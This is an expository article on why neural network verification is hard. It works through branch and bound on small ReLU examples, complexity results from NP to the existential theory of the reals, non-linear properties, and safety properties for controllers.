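# What makes neural network verification hard: predicate degree, input dimensionality, property arity and model complexity

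## Verification as a search for a counterexample

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on a whole set of inputs, rather than on a sample of them. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a requirement on the outputs. It either finds an input in the set for which the network's output violates the requirement, or proves that the set contains no such input. Testing can find a violation but cannot prove that there is none, because even a small set of inputs usually has infinitely many members.

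ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for avoiding mid-air collisions, is the oldest benchmark in the field, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025). Each network takes five measurements of an aircraft and an intruder (distance, angles, speeds) and outputs one of five advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". The engineers who designed the system required, for example, that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver for checking such requirements. More than a dozen verifiers now exist, and there is a yearly competition for them. In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) gave a current verifier an hour per question on the ACAS Xu networks, and it still ran out of time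 on some questions, even though these networks have only five inputs and an image classifier has hundreds or thousands.

### Networks, properties and counterexamples

A feedforward network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes an input vector x and outputs f(Ax + b), where A is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of constants and f is an activation function. That output is the input of the next layer. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a ReLU network as one in which every f is either the identity or the ReLU, the function max(0, z). A ReLU neuron has two phases. It is active when z is positive, and outputs z, and inactive when z is negative, and outputs 0. Verification takes place after training, so the weights are constants and only the input varies.

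A property consists of a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output. The network N has the property if, for every input x,

P(x) implies Q(N(x)).

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives an example in which the inputs are the 784 pixel values of a handwritten digit. P holds for an image if each pixel is within 0.1 of its value in a chosen picture, and Q holds if the network gives the image the same label as that picture. Most verifiers accept only conditions built from linear inequalities, in which unknowns can be multiplied by constants and added together but not multiplied by one another.

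A counterexample is an input x for which P(x) holds and Q(N(x)) fails. Verifiers work with this negated form of the property. VNN-LIB, the standard language for specifying verification problems, cannot express "for every input", so, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, whoever writes the specification must negate the property by hand and ask for an input that breaks it. This makes the terms for the results counterintuitive. "Satisfiable" (SAT) means that some input satisfies the negated property, so the network has failed. "Unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) means that no input does, so the property is proved.

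A single input that violates the property settles a satisfiable question. Anyone can run the network on that input and confirm the violation, however the input was found. An unsatisfiable question requires an argument that covers the whole input set, because even a million inputs without a violation don't rule out a violation elsewhere in the set. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) describes the difference in terms of witnesses: an unsafe answer needs one witness, while a safe answer has to establish an inequality that holds for every input in the set.

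Most of these proofs apply to a network that computes with real numbers, but a network running on a chip uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. Cordeiro and colleagues list this discrepancy as an unsolved problem.

### Two neurons, worked by hand

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show the main techniques both failing and succeeding:

N(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(−x1 − x2).

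When x1 + x2 is positive, the left-hand neuron outputs x1 + x2 and the right-hand neuron outputs 0. When the sum is negative, the left-hand neuron outputs 0 and the right-hand neuron outputs −(x1 + x2). So N(x) equals |x1 + x2|. Let P be the condition that both inputs lie between −1 and 1, written [−1, 1]², and let Q be N(x) ≤ 3. The property is true, since |x1 + x2| is never more than 2 on this square. However, a verifier has only the formula with the two ReLUs, and nobody can simplify a real network's formula by eye.

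Interval arithmetic is the way to bound the output that takes the least computation. It replaces every number with a range and computes with the ranges. Both inputs have the range [−1, 1], so x1 + x2 has the range [−2, 2], and so does −x1 − x2. Applying the ReLU to the ends of [−2, 2] gives [0, 2] for each neuron, and adding the two gives [0, 4]. The upper bound of 4 is more than 3, so the proof fails.

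It fails because an output of 4 would require both neurons to output 2 at the same time, which never happens. Interval arithmetic does not track how one quantity depends on another. Albarghouthi gives a starker example, a network that computes x + (−x). Its output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the interval bound is [−1, 1].

An interval bound is an example of a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows every true behaviour of the network and possibly some false ones. If no behaviour in the relaxation breaks the property, the network satisfies it. But a violation in the relaxation, such as the output 4 here, does not show that the network breaks the property, because the network may never produce that behaviour.

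The bound on N is loose because the argument of each neuron ranges from −2 to 2, so each neuron may be active or inactive. Such neurons are called unstable. On the smaller square [0, 1]², x1 + x2 cannot be negative, so the left-hand neuron is always active and the right-hand one is always inactive. Both are therefore stable, and interval arithmetic gives the exact maximum, 2.

On the larger square, we can prove the property by considering the two signs of x1 + x2 separately. If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the left-hand neuron is active with an output between 0 and 2, and the right-hand neuron outputs 0, so N(x) ≤ 2. If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the neurons swap roles and the same argument gives N(x) ≤ 2. Every input in the square falls under one of these cases, so the property holds.

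### Branch and bound

This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier bounds the output, and if the bound does not prove the property, it splits the problem in two and repeats the process on each part. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes most modern verifiers as combinations of case splitting and bound propagation. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains that the two phases of a ReLU cover every possible value of its argument, so proving the property for both phases proves it for the whole problem. A counterexample in either phase ends the search.

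A verifier can split on a neuron, as above, or on an input. Splitting the range of x1 at 0 gives two rectangles. On the rectangle where x1 is at most 0, the sum x1 + x2 runs from −2 to 1, so the left-hand neuron outputs at most 1, the right-hand one at most 2, and the interval bound is 3. The bound on the other rectangle is also 3. This proves N(x) ≤ 3 but not N(x) ≤ 2.5. To prove N(x) ≤ 2.5, the verifier has to split x2 as well, which gives four squares with a bound of 2 on each. Splitting on the sign of x1 + x2 gave the same bound with two subproblems.

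Another advantage of splitting on neurons is that it always terminates. A network with u unstable neurons has at most 2^u combinations of phases, and once every phase is settled, the network is a single affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant) whose maximum a verifier can compute exactly. Splitting on inputs may never terminate. For example, suppose a verifier must prove that the output of the earlier network x + (−x) is at most 0. On any piece of the input range of width w, the interval bound is w, and finer splitting makes w smaller but never 0, so the verifier never completes the proof. Each additional input that is split also multiplies the number of pieces, which is why, according to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), recent work has mostly moved to splitting on neurons.

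A better relaxation can replace a split. Albarghouthi describes one that encloses an unstable ReLU between two parallel sloping lines. If the argument z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, both lines have slope u/(u − l), and the upper one passes through (l, 0) and (u, u). For the neurons of N, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. The left-hand neuron therefore outputs at most (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, and the right-hand one at most −(x1 + x2)/2 + 1. Adding these bounds cancels the inputs and leaves 2, which is the exact bound. No split is needed because the sloping lines, unlike intervals, preserve how each neuron depends on the inputs.

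Even with a good relaxation, a verifier may have to split when a few copies of N share inputs. Suppose a network computes |x1 − x2|, |x2 − x3| and |x1 − x3|, each with the same pair of opposed ReLUs, and adds them up, with every input between 0 and 1. The total is never more than 2, because the three gaps between three numbers add up to twice the gap between the largest and the smallest. But the sloping lines allow each pair of neurons to contribute 1 independently of the others, which gives a bound of 3. To prove that the total is at most 2.5, a verifier has to split. If it first separates x1 ≥ x2 from x1 ≤ x2, the bound is still 3 on both sides. On the side where x1 ≥ x2, it can split again on the order of x2 and x3. If x2 ≥ x3, then x1 ≥ x3 follows, every phase is settled, and the bound drops to 2. If x2 ≤ x3, the order of x1 and x3 remains open, the bound stays at 3, and the verifier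 needs a third split. The other side works the same way, so the search ends with six subproblems, one for each ordering of the three numbers.

Soltanalian generalizes this construction to any graph. Each vertex gets an input between 0 and 1, and the network adds up |xi − xj| over all edges. The network's maximum output is the size of the graph's largest cut, which is the largest number of edges that can run between two groups when the vertices are divided in two. Verifying a network made only of copies of N is therefore as hard as finding the largest cut, a classic hard problem.

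The order of the splits can also greatly affect the running time. Swisa and Katz illustrate this with the network −ReLU(2·x1) + ReLU(x1 − x2), where x1 lies between −1 and 1, x2 lies between 0 and 1, and the verifier searches for an output of −0.5 or less. If it splits first on the neuron with argument 2·x1, it can rule out the inactive case immediately, because x1 and x1 − x2 are then both at most 0 and the output is 0. If it splits first on the neuron with argument x1 − x2, the inactive case gives only x1 ≤ x2, which leaves the sign of x1 open. (Swisa and Katz write that the active case leaves it open too, but in that case x1 ≥ x2 ≥ 0.) Verifiers choose splits by rules of thumb, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) lists the common ones. For inputs, they split the widest range, or the range whose division promises the largest improvement in the bound. For neurons, they estimate the improvement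 from splitting each unstable ReLU and take the best. Swisa and Katz instead trained a policy to choose, and on ACAS Xu it cut the average running time by between 6% and 56% compared with the fixed rules, so part of a problem's apparent difficulty comes from the solver's choices.

A verifier that keeps splitting until it has an answer is complete, meaning that with enough time and exact arithmetic it always returns a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier stops after the relaxation. It runs in polynomial time but sometimes returns "unknown". *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes this trade-off.

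### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Complexity theory measures how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the question, which here means the number of neurons and weights and the number of digits in the weights. It usually considers the worst case, the question of each size that takes the most work. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its work never exceeds some fixed power of the size n, such as n² or n³. Doubling the size then multiplies this limit by a constant. With exponential growth, such as 2^n, adding one neuron can double the work.

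NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of them. coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a certificate. For ReLU networks and linear properties, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, and deciding whether the property holds for every input is coNP-complete. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), the second question is the one that complete verifiers answer.

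Katz and colleagues (2017) used the obvious certificate for "yes", the counterexample itself: one guesses an input, runs the network and checks the output. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, noticed a gap in this argument. The inputs are real numbers, and the argument does not guarantee that some counterexample has few enough digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess each ReLU's phase, active or inactive, and replace the ReLU with linear constraints. For a neuron with argument z and output y, these are z ≥ 0 and y = z if it is active, and z ≤ 0 and y = 0 if it is inactive. The result is a system of linear equations and inequalities, and linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether it has a solution.

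For N on the square [−1, 1]² there are four guesses. If exactly one neuron is active, the largest output the linear constraints allow is 2. If both are active or both are inactive, x1 + x2 must be 0, and so must the output. No guess allows an output above 3, so the property N(x) ≤ 3 has no counterexample. If a property does have a counterexample, at least one guess works, and that guess, with one bit per neuron, is the short certificate. The extended version of the paper, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), also closes the original gap. A linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution has one with few digits, so whenever a counterexample exists, a short one exists too.

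It remains to show that the problem is at least as hard as everything else in NP. The standard method is to take a problem already known to be NP-complete and disguise it as a verification problem. Here it is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses by "and", and each clause joins three literals by "or", a literal being a true-or-false variable or its negation. Bollig uses the formula

(X1 or X2 or X3) and (not X1 or X2 or not X3) and (not X2 or X3 or X4),

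and the question is whether some choice of truth values makes all the clauses true. To turn the formula into a network, use one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so that the negation of x is 1 − x. For a clause whose literals have the values a, b and c, compute

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

If all three literals are 0, this expression is 0. If at least one is 1, the argument of the ReLU is 0 or less, so the expression is 1. The sum over all clauses is the number of satisfied clauses, and the formula is satisfiable exactly when some input of zeros and ones makes this sum equal the total number of clauses.

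The network also accepts inputs that are neither 0 nor 1, and these would ruin the construction. Set every input to ½. Every literal then has the value ½, every clause adds up to 3/2, and every clause counts as satisfied, whatever the formula. The proof therefore needs a component that detects inputs between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small number ε, in the belief that its output lies between 0 and ε only when x is close to 0 or to 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that it lies there for every x from 0 to 1, so the component excludes nothing. Their replacement is

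ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) − ½,

which equals |x − ½| − ½ and is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. The two opposed ReLUs are those of N, with x and −½ as the inputs. Katz and colleagues repaired the same step differently in a later version of their paper. Nobody had doubted the theorem itself, but for some years the standard citation for it contained two faulty steps.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a version in which the network needs no extra outputs to check that its inputs are 0 or 1. A positive literal has the value 0 for inputs up to ½ and rises to 1 as the input goes from ½ to 1; a negated literal has the value 0 for inputs from ½ upwards and rises to 1 as the input falls from ½ to 0. An input of ½ therefore makes both a variable and its negation false, and Wurm proves that rounding real inputs to zeros and ones never lowers the network's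 output. For a formula with m clauses, the property to verify is a single linear inequality, "the output is at most m − ½". It has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so finding counterexamples is NP-hard and proving their absence is coNP-hard.

Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP are different classes. If they are, the coNP half implies that, for any method of writing proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time, some networks have the property but every proof of it is very long. Faster hardware cannot shorten these proofs, and their length is an obstacle apart from the time needed to find them.

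Verification is already hard for networks with a single hidden layer, as Sälzer and Lange show, and for networks with a single input and layers four neurons wide, as *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows. It also stays hard under small random changes to the weights. Soltanalian lets an adversary choose a network, then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. No complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time on the resulting networks for every choice of the adversary, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP quickly, which few believe. These results concern the worst network someone could construct. Soltanalian says that the theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard, and NP-completeness does not predict how hard any particular network is to verify.

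Some restrictions make the problem easy. Without ReLUs, so that every activation is the identity, verification is a single linear program. With a fixed number of ReLUs, it takes polynomial time, because a verifier can try every combination of phases. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in a quantity k if its running time is at most a factor that depends only on k, and may be exponential, times a polynomial in the problem's size. Trying every combination of phases for u unstable neurons requires solving at most 2^u linear programs, so ReLU verification is fixed-parameter tractable in u. A running time such as n^k is also polynomial for every fixed k, but it doesn't meet this definition and is far worse. For n = 1000 and k = 10, 2^k · n is about a million, while n^k is 10^30.

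The existential theory of the reals (∃R) is the class of problems equivalent to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It contains NP, and most researchers think it is larger. The difference comes from multiplying unknowns together. The equation x² = 2 has irrational solutions, and a chain of n equations in which each unknown is the square of the one before, starting from 2, forces a number with about 2^n binary digits. Guessing a solution and checking it, the method that defines NP, then no longer works in any obvious way. ReLU networks with linear properties avoid this because their weights are constants. Wurm observes that if the weights are unknowns too, every neuron multiplies unknowns together, and the problem becomes ∃R-complete even for networks without ReLUs.

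All of this concerns properties of the form "every input satisfying P gives an output satisfying Q". Some questions have a more complicated form. For example, a backdoor in an image classifier is a small patch that causes every image carrying it to receive one particular label. A backdoor exists if there is a single patch that works for all images. Wurm proves that when the patch uses a finite set of pixel values, deciding whether one exists is one level above NP and coNP in the polynomial hierarchy.

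### Counting the unknowns

A decision variable is an unknown whose value the verifier must determine. In the baseline problem, the decision variables are the input coordinates, which are real, and the phases of the unstable neurons, which are binary. For N on [−1, 1]² there are two of each. In general, a search for a counterexample involving k runs of a network with d inputs and at most u unstable neurons per run has k·d real variables and at most k·u binary ones.

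Running the network on fixed inputs determines every phase, and linear programming finds the inputs once the phases are fixed. A verifier therefore has to search over only one of the two, so it can split on either.

Varying one factor at a time shows how the count changes. The table divides the material this way for convenience, but the division is not an established theory, and the factors overlap.

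| Factor | What it does to the unknowns | Example with N |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of the predicates | Adds none, but the problem left after settling the phases is no longer a linear program | Replace the square by the disc x1² + x2² ≤ 1: still 2 inputs and 2 phases |
| Non-linear operations in the network | Replaces the choice between two phases by a curve or a product, which no finite list of linear cases describes | Replace each ReLU by a smooth S-shaped function |
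| Input dimension (d) | Adds one real unknown per input and run | Replace x1 + x2 by a sum of ten inputs: 10 inputs, still 2 phases |
| Extent of the input region | Adds no real unknowns, but makes more neurons unstable | On [0, 1]² no phase is open; on [−1, 1]² both are |
| Property arity (k) | Multiplies both sorts by the number of runs | Compare N at two points, as monotonicity requires: 4 inputs and 4 phases |
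| Model complexity | Adds up to one phase per neuron and run | Three copies of N on three shared inputs: 3 inputs and 6 phases |

The number of phase combinations is an upper limit on the cases a search must check, and often a poor estimate of how many it does check. The two phases of N give four combinations, but one split settles both phases because the neurons have opposite arguments. The three linked copies have 6 phases and so 64 combinations, of which the search above needed six. Conversely, a question with few unknowns can take a lot of computation if the problem left after the last split is hard. This happens when the degree of the predicates rises from one to two, which doesn't increase the number of combinations.

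## The degree of the predicates in a property

The predicates of a property are the equations and inequalities that make up its precondition P and postcondition Q. The predicate degree is the highest polynomial degree among them, with the network's inputs and outputs as the variables. A threshold on the output, such as N(x) ≤ 3, has degree 1. Comparisons between outputs also have degree 1, and they are enough to express that a classifier keeps its label or that an ACAS Xu network avoids a certain advisory.

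A property about energy can have degree 2. In *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict the next state of a damped pendulum from its current state, which consists of a horizontal position, a height h and an angular velocity ω. A pendulum of mass m and length l has the energy mgh + ½ml²ω², where g is the gravitational acceleration. Friction only removes energy, so the predicted state should never have more energy than the current one. This property is quadratic because the energy contains ω². If the state contained the pendulum's angle θ instead of its height, the energy would contain cos θ, and the property would have no finite degree.

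Exponentials enter through probabilities. A classifier usually converts its outputs y1, y2, … into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^yj by the sum of all the exponentials. Qin and colleagues wanted a classifier's likely mistakes to be mild, so that it might confuse a hamster with a mouse but not with a truck. They gave each label j a distance dj from the true label and required the expected distance to be at most ε. Multiplying out the softmax turns this into

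Σ e^yj · (dj − ε) ≤ 0,

and no polynomial equals e^y.

The degree of a predicate depends on how the property is written. For example, x1² ≤ 1 is quadratic, but it has the same solutions as −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, which a linear verifier accepts. The rest of this section covers constraints that have no equivalent linear form.

### What remains after the phases are settled

If a property is linear, fixing every neuron's phase reduces verification to a linear program. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states that a verifier can solve a problem exactly when the network, the input constraints and the output constraints are all piecewise linear. A quadratic constraint makes the problem for each combination of phases harder. How much harder depends on whether the constraint confines the counterexample to a convex set, one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

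Suppose the precondition for N is the disc x1² + x2² ≤ 1 instead of the square [−1, 1]². With the left-hand neuron active and the right-hand one inactive, the verifier has to maximise x1 + x2 over half of the disc. The maximum is √2, where both inputs equal 1/√2. This half-disc is convex, and on a convex set every local maximum of a linear function is also a global maximum. Interior-point methods, the standard algorithms for convex problems, can therefore approximate the answer to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time. They cannot produce it exactly as a finite decimal, because √2 is irrational.

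Negating the postcondition can make the verifier search outside a disc, and that area is not convex. If the disc is part of the precondition P, the verifier searches inside it. But if the postcondition Q requires the outputs to satisfy y1² + … + ym² ≤ 1, the verifier searches for outputs outside this ball. It does this by maximising a sum of squares, which can have local maxima at many corners of the region. The same inequality can therefore be easy to handle in the precondition and hard in the postcondition. The pendulum property is non-convex in either position because the squares of the old and new angular velocities appear with opposite signs.

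Solving non-convex quadratic constraints is NP-hard even without a network. The equation x(x − 1) = 0 holds only for 0 and 1, so a precondition can restrict the inputs to truth values and encode a 3-SAT formula directly. With linear properties, the hardness proof needed two opposed ReLUs to restrict the inputs this way.

### Why degree 2 is already the general case

Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024) report in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* that deciding whether a system of quadratic equations has a real solution is ∃R-complete, even when every variable must lie between −1 and 1. The problem is therefore not known to be in NP. It can be turned into a verification problem by using the system as the precondition, a network that outputs 0 for every input, and a postcondition that requires an output of at least 1. Every solution of the system is then a counterexample,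 so finding counterexamples to quadratic properties is ∃R-hard even for a network with constant output.

A real ReLU network does not push the problem any higher. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, describe a ReLU with argument z and output y by three constraints:

y ≥ 0, y − z ≥ 0 and y(y − z) = 0.

A ReLU y = max(0, z) can be encoded as y(y − z) = 0 with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. The equation allows only y = 0 or y = z, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. A ReLU network and a polynomial property therefore form one system of polynomial constraints, which puts the verification problem in ∃R. A quadratic system need not be as hard as the hardest problems in ∃R. When the property is linear, the encoding still produces a quadratic system, but the problem stays in NP because each product only expresses a choice between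 two linear cases.

The numbers can still be long when the variables are confined to a box, because repeatedly squaring ½ produces about as many digits as repeatedly squaring 2. Schaefer and colleagues place ∃R within PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and note that nobody has ruled out ∃R = NP.

Degrees above 2 do not lead to a harder class, because extra variables can reduce them to 2. For example, x1³·x2 ≤ 1 can be written as v·x2 ≤ 1, where u = x1² and v = u·x1. Ten successive squarings express x^1024. In the first example, x1 determines both u and v, so they add no free choices, but a verifier that relaxes each product separately adds an error each time.

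Several equations of low degree can also be as hard to solve as one equation of higher degree. Squaring the equations of a quadratic system and adding the squares gives one equation of degree 4 with the same real solutions, so deciding whether a single equation of degree 4 has a real solution is already ∃R-complete. For a single equation of degree 3 or less, this takes only polynomial time. Schaefer and colleagues also report a polynomial-time method for any fixed number of variables, whatever the degree. This matters for networks that steer vehicles, which often have only a few inputs, because the inputs are the only unknowns left once the phases are fixed.

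### Two quadratic properties of N

A verifier that relies on linear programs needs linear bounds on every product. Garth McCormick published the usual ones in 1976, and *On convex envelopes of bilinear terms over polygonal domains* (2026) calls them a standard component of modern solvers for global optimisation. Suppose that l1 ≤ x1 ≤ u1 and l2 ≤ x2 ≤ u2. Then x1 − l1 and x2 − l2 are both at least 0, and so is their product. Multiplying it out gives

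x1·x2 ≥ l2·x1 + l1·x2 − l1·l2.

The other three combinations of a lower or upper limit for each variable give three more bounds. On [−1, 1]² the four are

- x1·x2 ≥ x1 + x2 − 1
- x1·x2 ≥ −x1 − x2 − 1
- x1·x2 ≤ 1 + x1 − x2
- x1·x2 ≤ 1 − x1 + x2.

The bounds are loosest at the centre of the box, where the product is 0 but they allow anything from −1 to 1. *Exact Spinal Optima and Numerical Bounds for the Single-Root Maximum Overhang Problem* (2026) notes that, in general, the error on each side at the centre is a quarter of the product of the two widths. Halving both widths therefore divides this error by four.

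A verifier can prove the property N(x) ≤ 1 + x1·x2 on this square with one split on a neuron and no splits on the inputs. If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, then N(x) = x1 + x2, and the first bound in the list gives x1 + x2 ≤ 1 + x1·x2. If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then N(x) = −x1 − x2, and the second bound gives −x1 − x2 ≤ 1 + x1·x2.

Now take x1·x2 ≤ N(x)/2. This is also true: if the inputs have opposite signs, the product is at most 0, and if they have the same sign, the product is at most the smaller of |x1| and |x2|, which is at most their average. But at x1 = x2 = 0 the relaxation allows the product to be 1 while N is 0. Splitting on a neuron does not help, because this point belongs to both phases. Splitting x1 at 0 reduces the largest violation from 1 to ⅓, which occurs on the right half at x1 = ⅓, x2 = −⅓. If the verifier splits x2 at 0 as well, it gets four squares:

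- On [0, 1]², the upper bounds become x1·x2 ≤ x1 and x1·x2 ≤ x2. Their average is (x1 + x2)/2, which is N(x)/2.
- On [−1, 0]², they become x1·x2 ≤ −x1 and x1·x2 ≤ −x2, with the average −(x1 + x2)/2, again N(x)/2.
- On each of the other two squares, one of the bounds is x1·x2 ≤ 0, and N is never negative.

Both properties have degree 2, concern the same network on the same square, and hold with equality at some points, so neither has any margin. They differ in how hard they are to verify because one requires a lower bound on the product and the other an upper bound, and only the lower bound happens to fit the shape of N.

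Splitting cannot prove some true properties. For example, 4·x1·x2 ≤ N(x)² holds because N(x)² − 4·x1·x2 = (x1 − x2)². The two sides are equal wherever x1 = x2. McCormick's upper bound is strictly greater than the product everywhere inside a box, however small the box is, so every box with part of this diagonal in its interior still contains an apparent violation. Any finite division of the square into boxes leaves at least one such box, so the verifier keeps splitting forever.

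Optimisation researchers call the splitting of continuous variables spatial branch and bound, and *Global and Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Quadratic Programs* (2025) describes it as historically the most common approach to non-convex problems. *Constrained Pricing under Finite Mixtures of Logit* (2026) explains that it works because McCormick's bounds converge to the exact product as the intervals shrink. A verifier may need it because splitting on neurons alone can leave a non-convex problem in every phase combination, but it brings back the disadvantages of splitting on inputs.

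### Exact algebra and numerical tolerance

Algebraic methods can decide polynomial constraints without shrinking boxes. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which George Collins introduced in 1975, divides space into finitely many cells on which every polynomial in the problem keeps the same sign, so an algorithm has to test only one sample point per cell. The polynomial x² − 1 divides the number line into five cells: the points −1 and 1, the interval between them and the two rays outside.

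With two variables, the method first finds the values of x1 where the arrangement of the curves changes, then stacks cells above each resulting piece of the x1-axis. For the circle x1² + x2² = 1, these values are x1 = −1 and x1 = 1. The interval between them has five cells: the region below the circle, the lower arc, the interior, the upper arc and the region above the circle. Each of the two points has three cells and each outer ray has one, for a total of 13.

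The work of building a cylindrical algebraic decomposition grows doubly exponentially in the number of variables n, like 2^(2^n). *Deciding the Consistency of Non-Linear Real Arithmetic Constraints* (Ábrahám, Davenport and colleagues, 2020) notes that deciding only whether a solution exists takes singly exponential time in theory, but that no implementation had achieved this in general. Practical solvers save work by not building the whole decomposition. The method of Ábrahám and colleagues picks a point, finds which constraints it violates, and excludes a whole cell around it where the points fail for the same reason. It stops when it finds a solution or when the excluded cells cover the space. According to *Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition with Equational Constraints* (2019), the widely used solver Z3 also applies the theory of these decompositions without constructing one.

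This algebra does not cover sine or exponential constraints. Sine makes the problem undecidable if variables may take any real value. Because sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is a whole number, constraints with sine can encode whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide that for every equation. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (2012) proves that an algorithm does exist, for any computable functions, if the variables are bounded and the answer may be off by a small tolerance δ.

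*δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) defines a solver that answers either that the constraints have no solution, or that they have one after each is loosened by a tolerance δ. When the solver searches for a counterexample, "no solution" proves the property, but the other answer may be a false alarm. For example, the property sin(N(x)) ≤ 1 is true of every network. A counterexample would need sin(N(x)) > 1, but the loosened condition sin(N(x)) > 1 − δ has solutions, since N takes the value π/2 on the square. The solver may therefore report a possible violation however small δ is. If the property were sin(N(x)) ≤ 1.1, any δ below 0.1 would guarantee a proof. For functions computable in polynomial time, Gao and colleagues show that under mild assumptions the bounded problem with a tolerance is in NP, so giving up exactness near the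 boundary also lowers the worst-case complexity.

### Relaxing the property itself

Qin and colleagues replaced both the network and the non-linear property with convex relaxations and solved one convex problem, rather than trying to decide the property exactly. For a quadratic property, they introduced a new variable for each product of two inputs or outputs, bounded it with McCormick's inequalities, and linked all the products by requiring their matrix to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of the form αα^T is. For the softmax property, they enclosed each exponential between its curve and the straight line joining the curve's endpoints. Unlike a non-linear activation, which involves one neuron at a time, the property ties many outputs together.

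The method is incomplete, so they measured how often it failed to prove a property that held. For each test input, they tried to prove the property for all inputs within a small radius. They compared the share of test inputs for which the method succeeded with the share for which a gradient-based search found no counterexample. The share for which the property holds lies between the two. For the label distances on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the two shares differed by less than 0.9 percentage points at every radius up to 6/255 of the pixel range. They also tested a system that reads two handwritten digits and adds them, and required its expected error to stay below a limit. For this system, the difference was less than 1.5 points up to a radius of 2/255 but about 13 points at 6/255. They suspected the difference was larger because this property multiplies probabilities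 of different digits, and the relaxation handles such products poorly.

The pendulum has only three state variables, so the relaxation could be compared with a search over a fine grid of 239,000 points. At a radius of 0.02, the grid search found no violation for 73.98% of the test states, and the relaxation proved the property for 70.00%. At 0.06, the difference grew to 22.05 percentage points. The relaxation was about ten times as fast and also covers the states between grid points. Wider ranges loosen the ReLU bounds too, but they affect products more, because tripling the widths of the ranges of both factors makes McCormick's error nine times as large.

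Some recent work avoids high degrees by describing curved regions with linear pieces. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) takes a system controlled by a neural network and bounds its non-linear functions with piecewise linear ones. It encodes these bounds in a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, so discrete choices between pieces replace the high degree. On a set of benchmarks, it outperformed two established tools, OVERTVerify and CORA.

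Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Fit-LRP*, worked with a spacecraft that must approach a dock at no more than 3.3 metres per minute. In two dimensions, the velocities within this limit form a disc, so the constraint is quadratic. Their benchmark replaces it with eight linear limits of 3.049 metres per minute, which form an octagon inside the disc. A proof for the octagon also proves the original limit, but the octagon is up to about 8% stricter in some directions.

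The region of allowed states is still not convex, because it excludes the dock. But it is a union of four polytopes (regions with flat sides), and a linear program can handle each one. Most verifiers instead compute their final bound over the smallest box around the region. In one case, a quantity had to be negative, and its upper bound was +23.1 on the box but −0.82 on the actual region, so the exact region gave a proof without any split. On the hardest region, Yarbrough and colleagues reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 47. A non-convex region of degree 1 is thus much easier than one of degree 2, because it needs one linear program per piece.

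### How a safety proof produces a polynomial property

The quadratic properties in control come from mechanics. A car that brakes with constant deceleration B from speed v travels v²/(2B) before it stops. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use a cruise controller as their main example. A car follows another that drives at constant speed. The network receives the distance p between them and the rate v at which this distance changes, and chooses an acceleration a, the rate at which v changes. The controller may revise its choice every T seconds. A crash remains avoidable as long as p > 0 and

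2B·p ≥ v².

An acceptable choice has to preserve this condition. After T seconds the distance will be p + Tv + ½T²a and the relative speed v + Ta, so the main requirement on the network is

2B·(p + Tv + ½T²a) > (v + Ta)².

With B = 100 and T = 0.1, take p = 5 and v = −25, so the car is closing in. Full braking would take a distance of 625/200 = 3.125, which is less than the 5 available. If the network chooses a = 0, the remaining distance after 0.1 seconds is 2.5, and the car can no longer stop in time. In one of the trained networks, the verifier found wrong decisions around this state, and a simulation from there ended in a crash.

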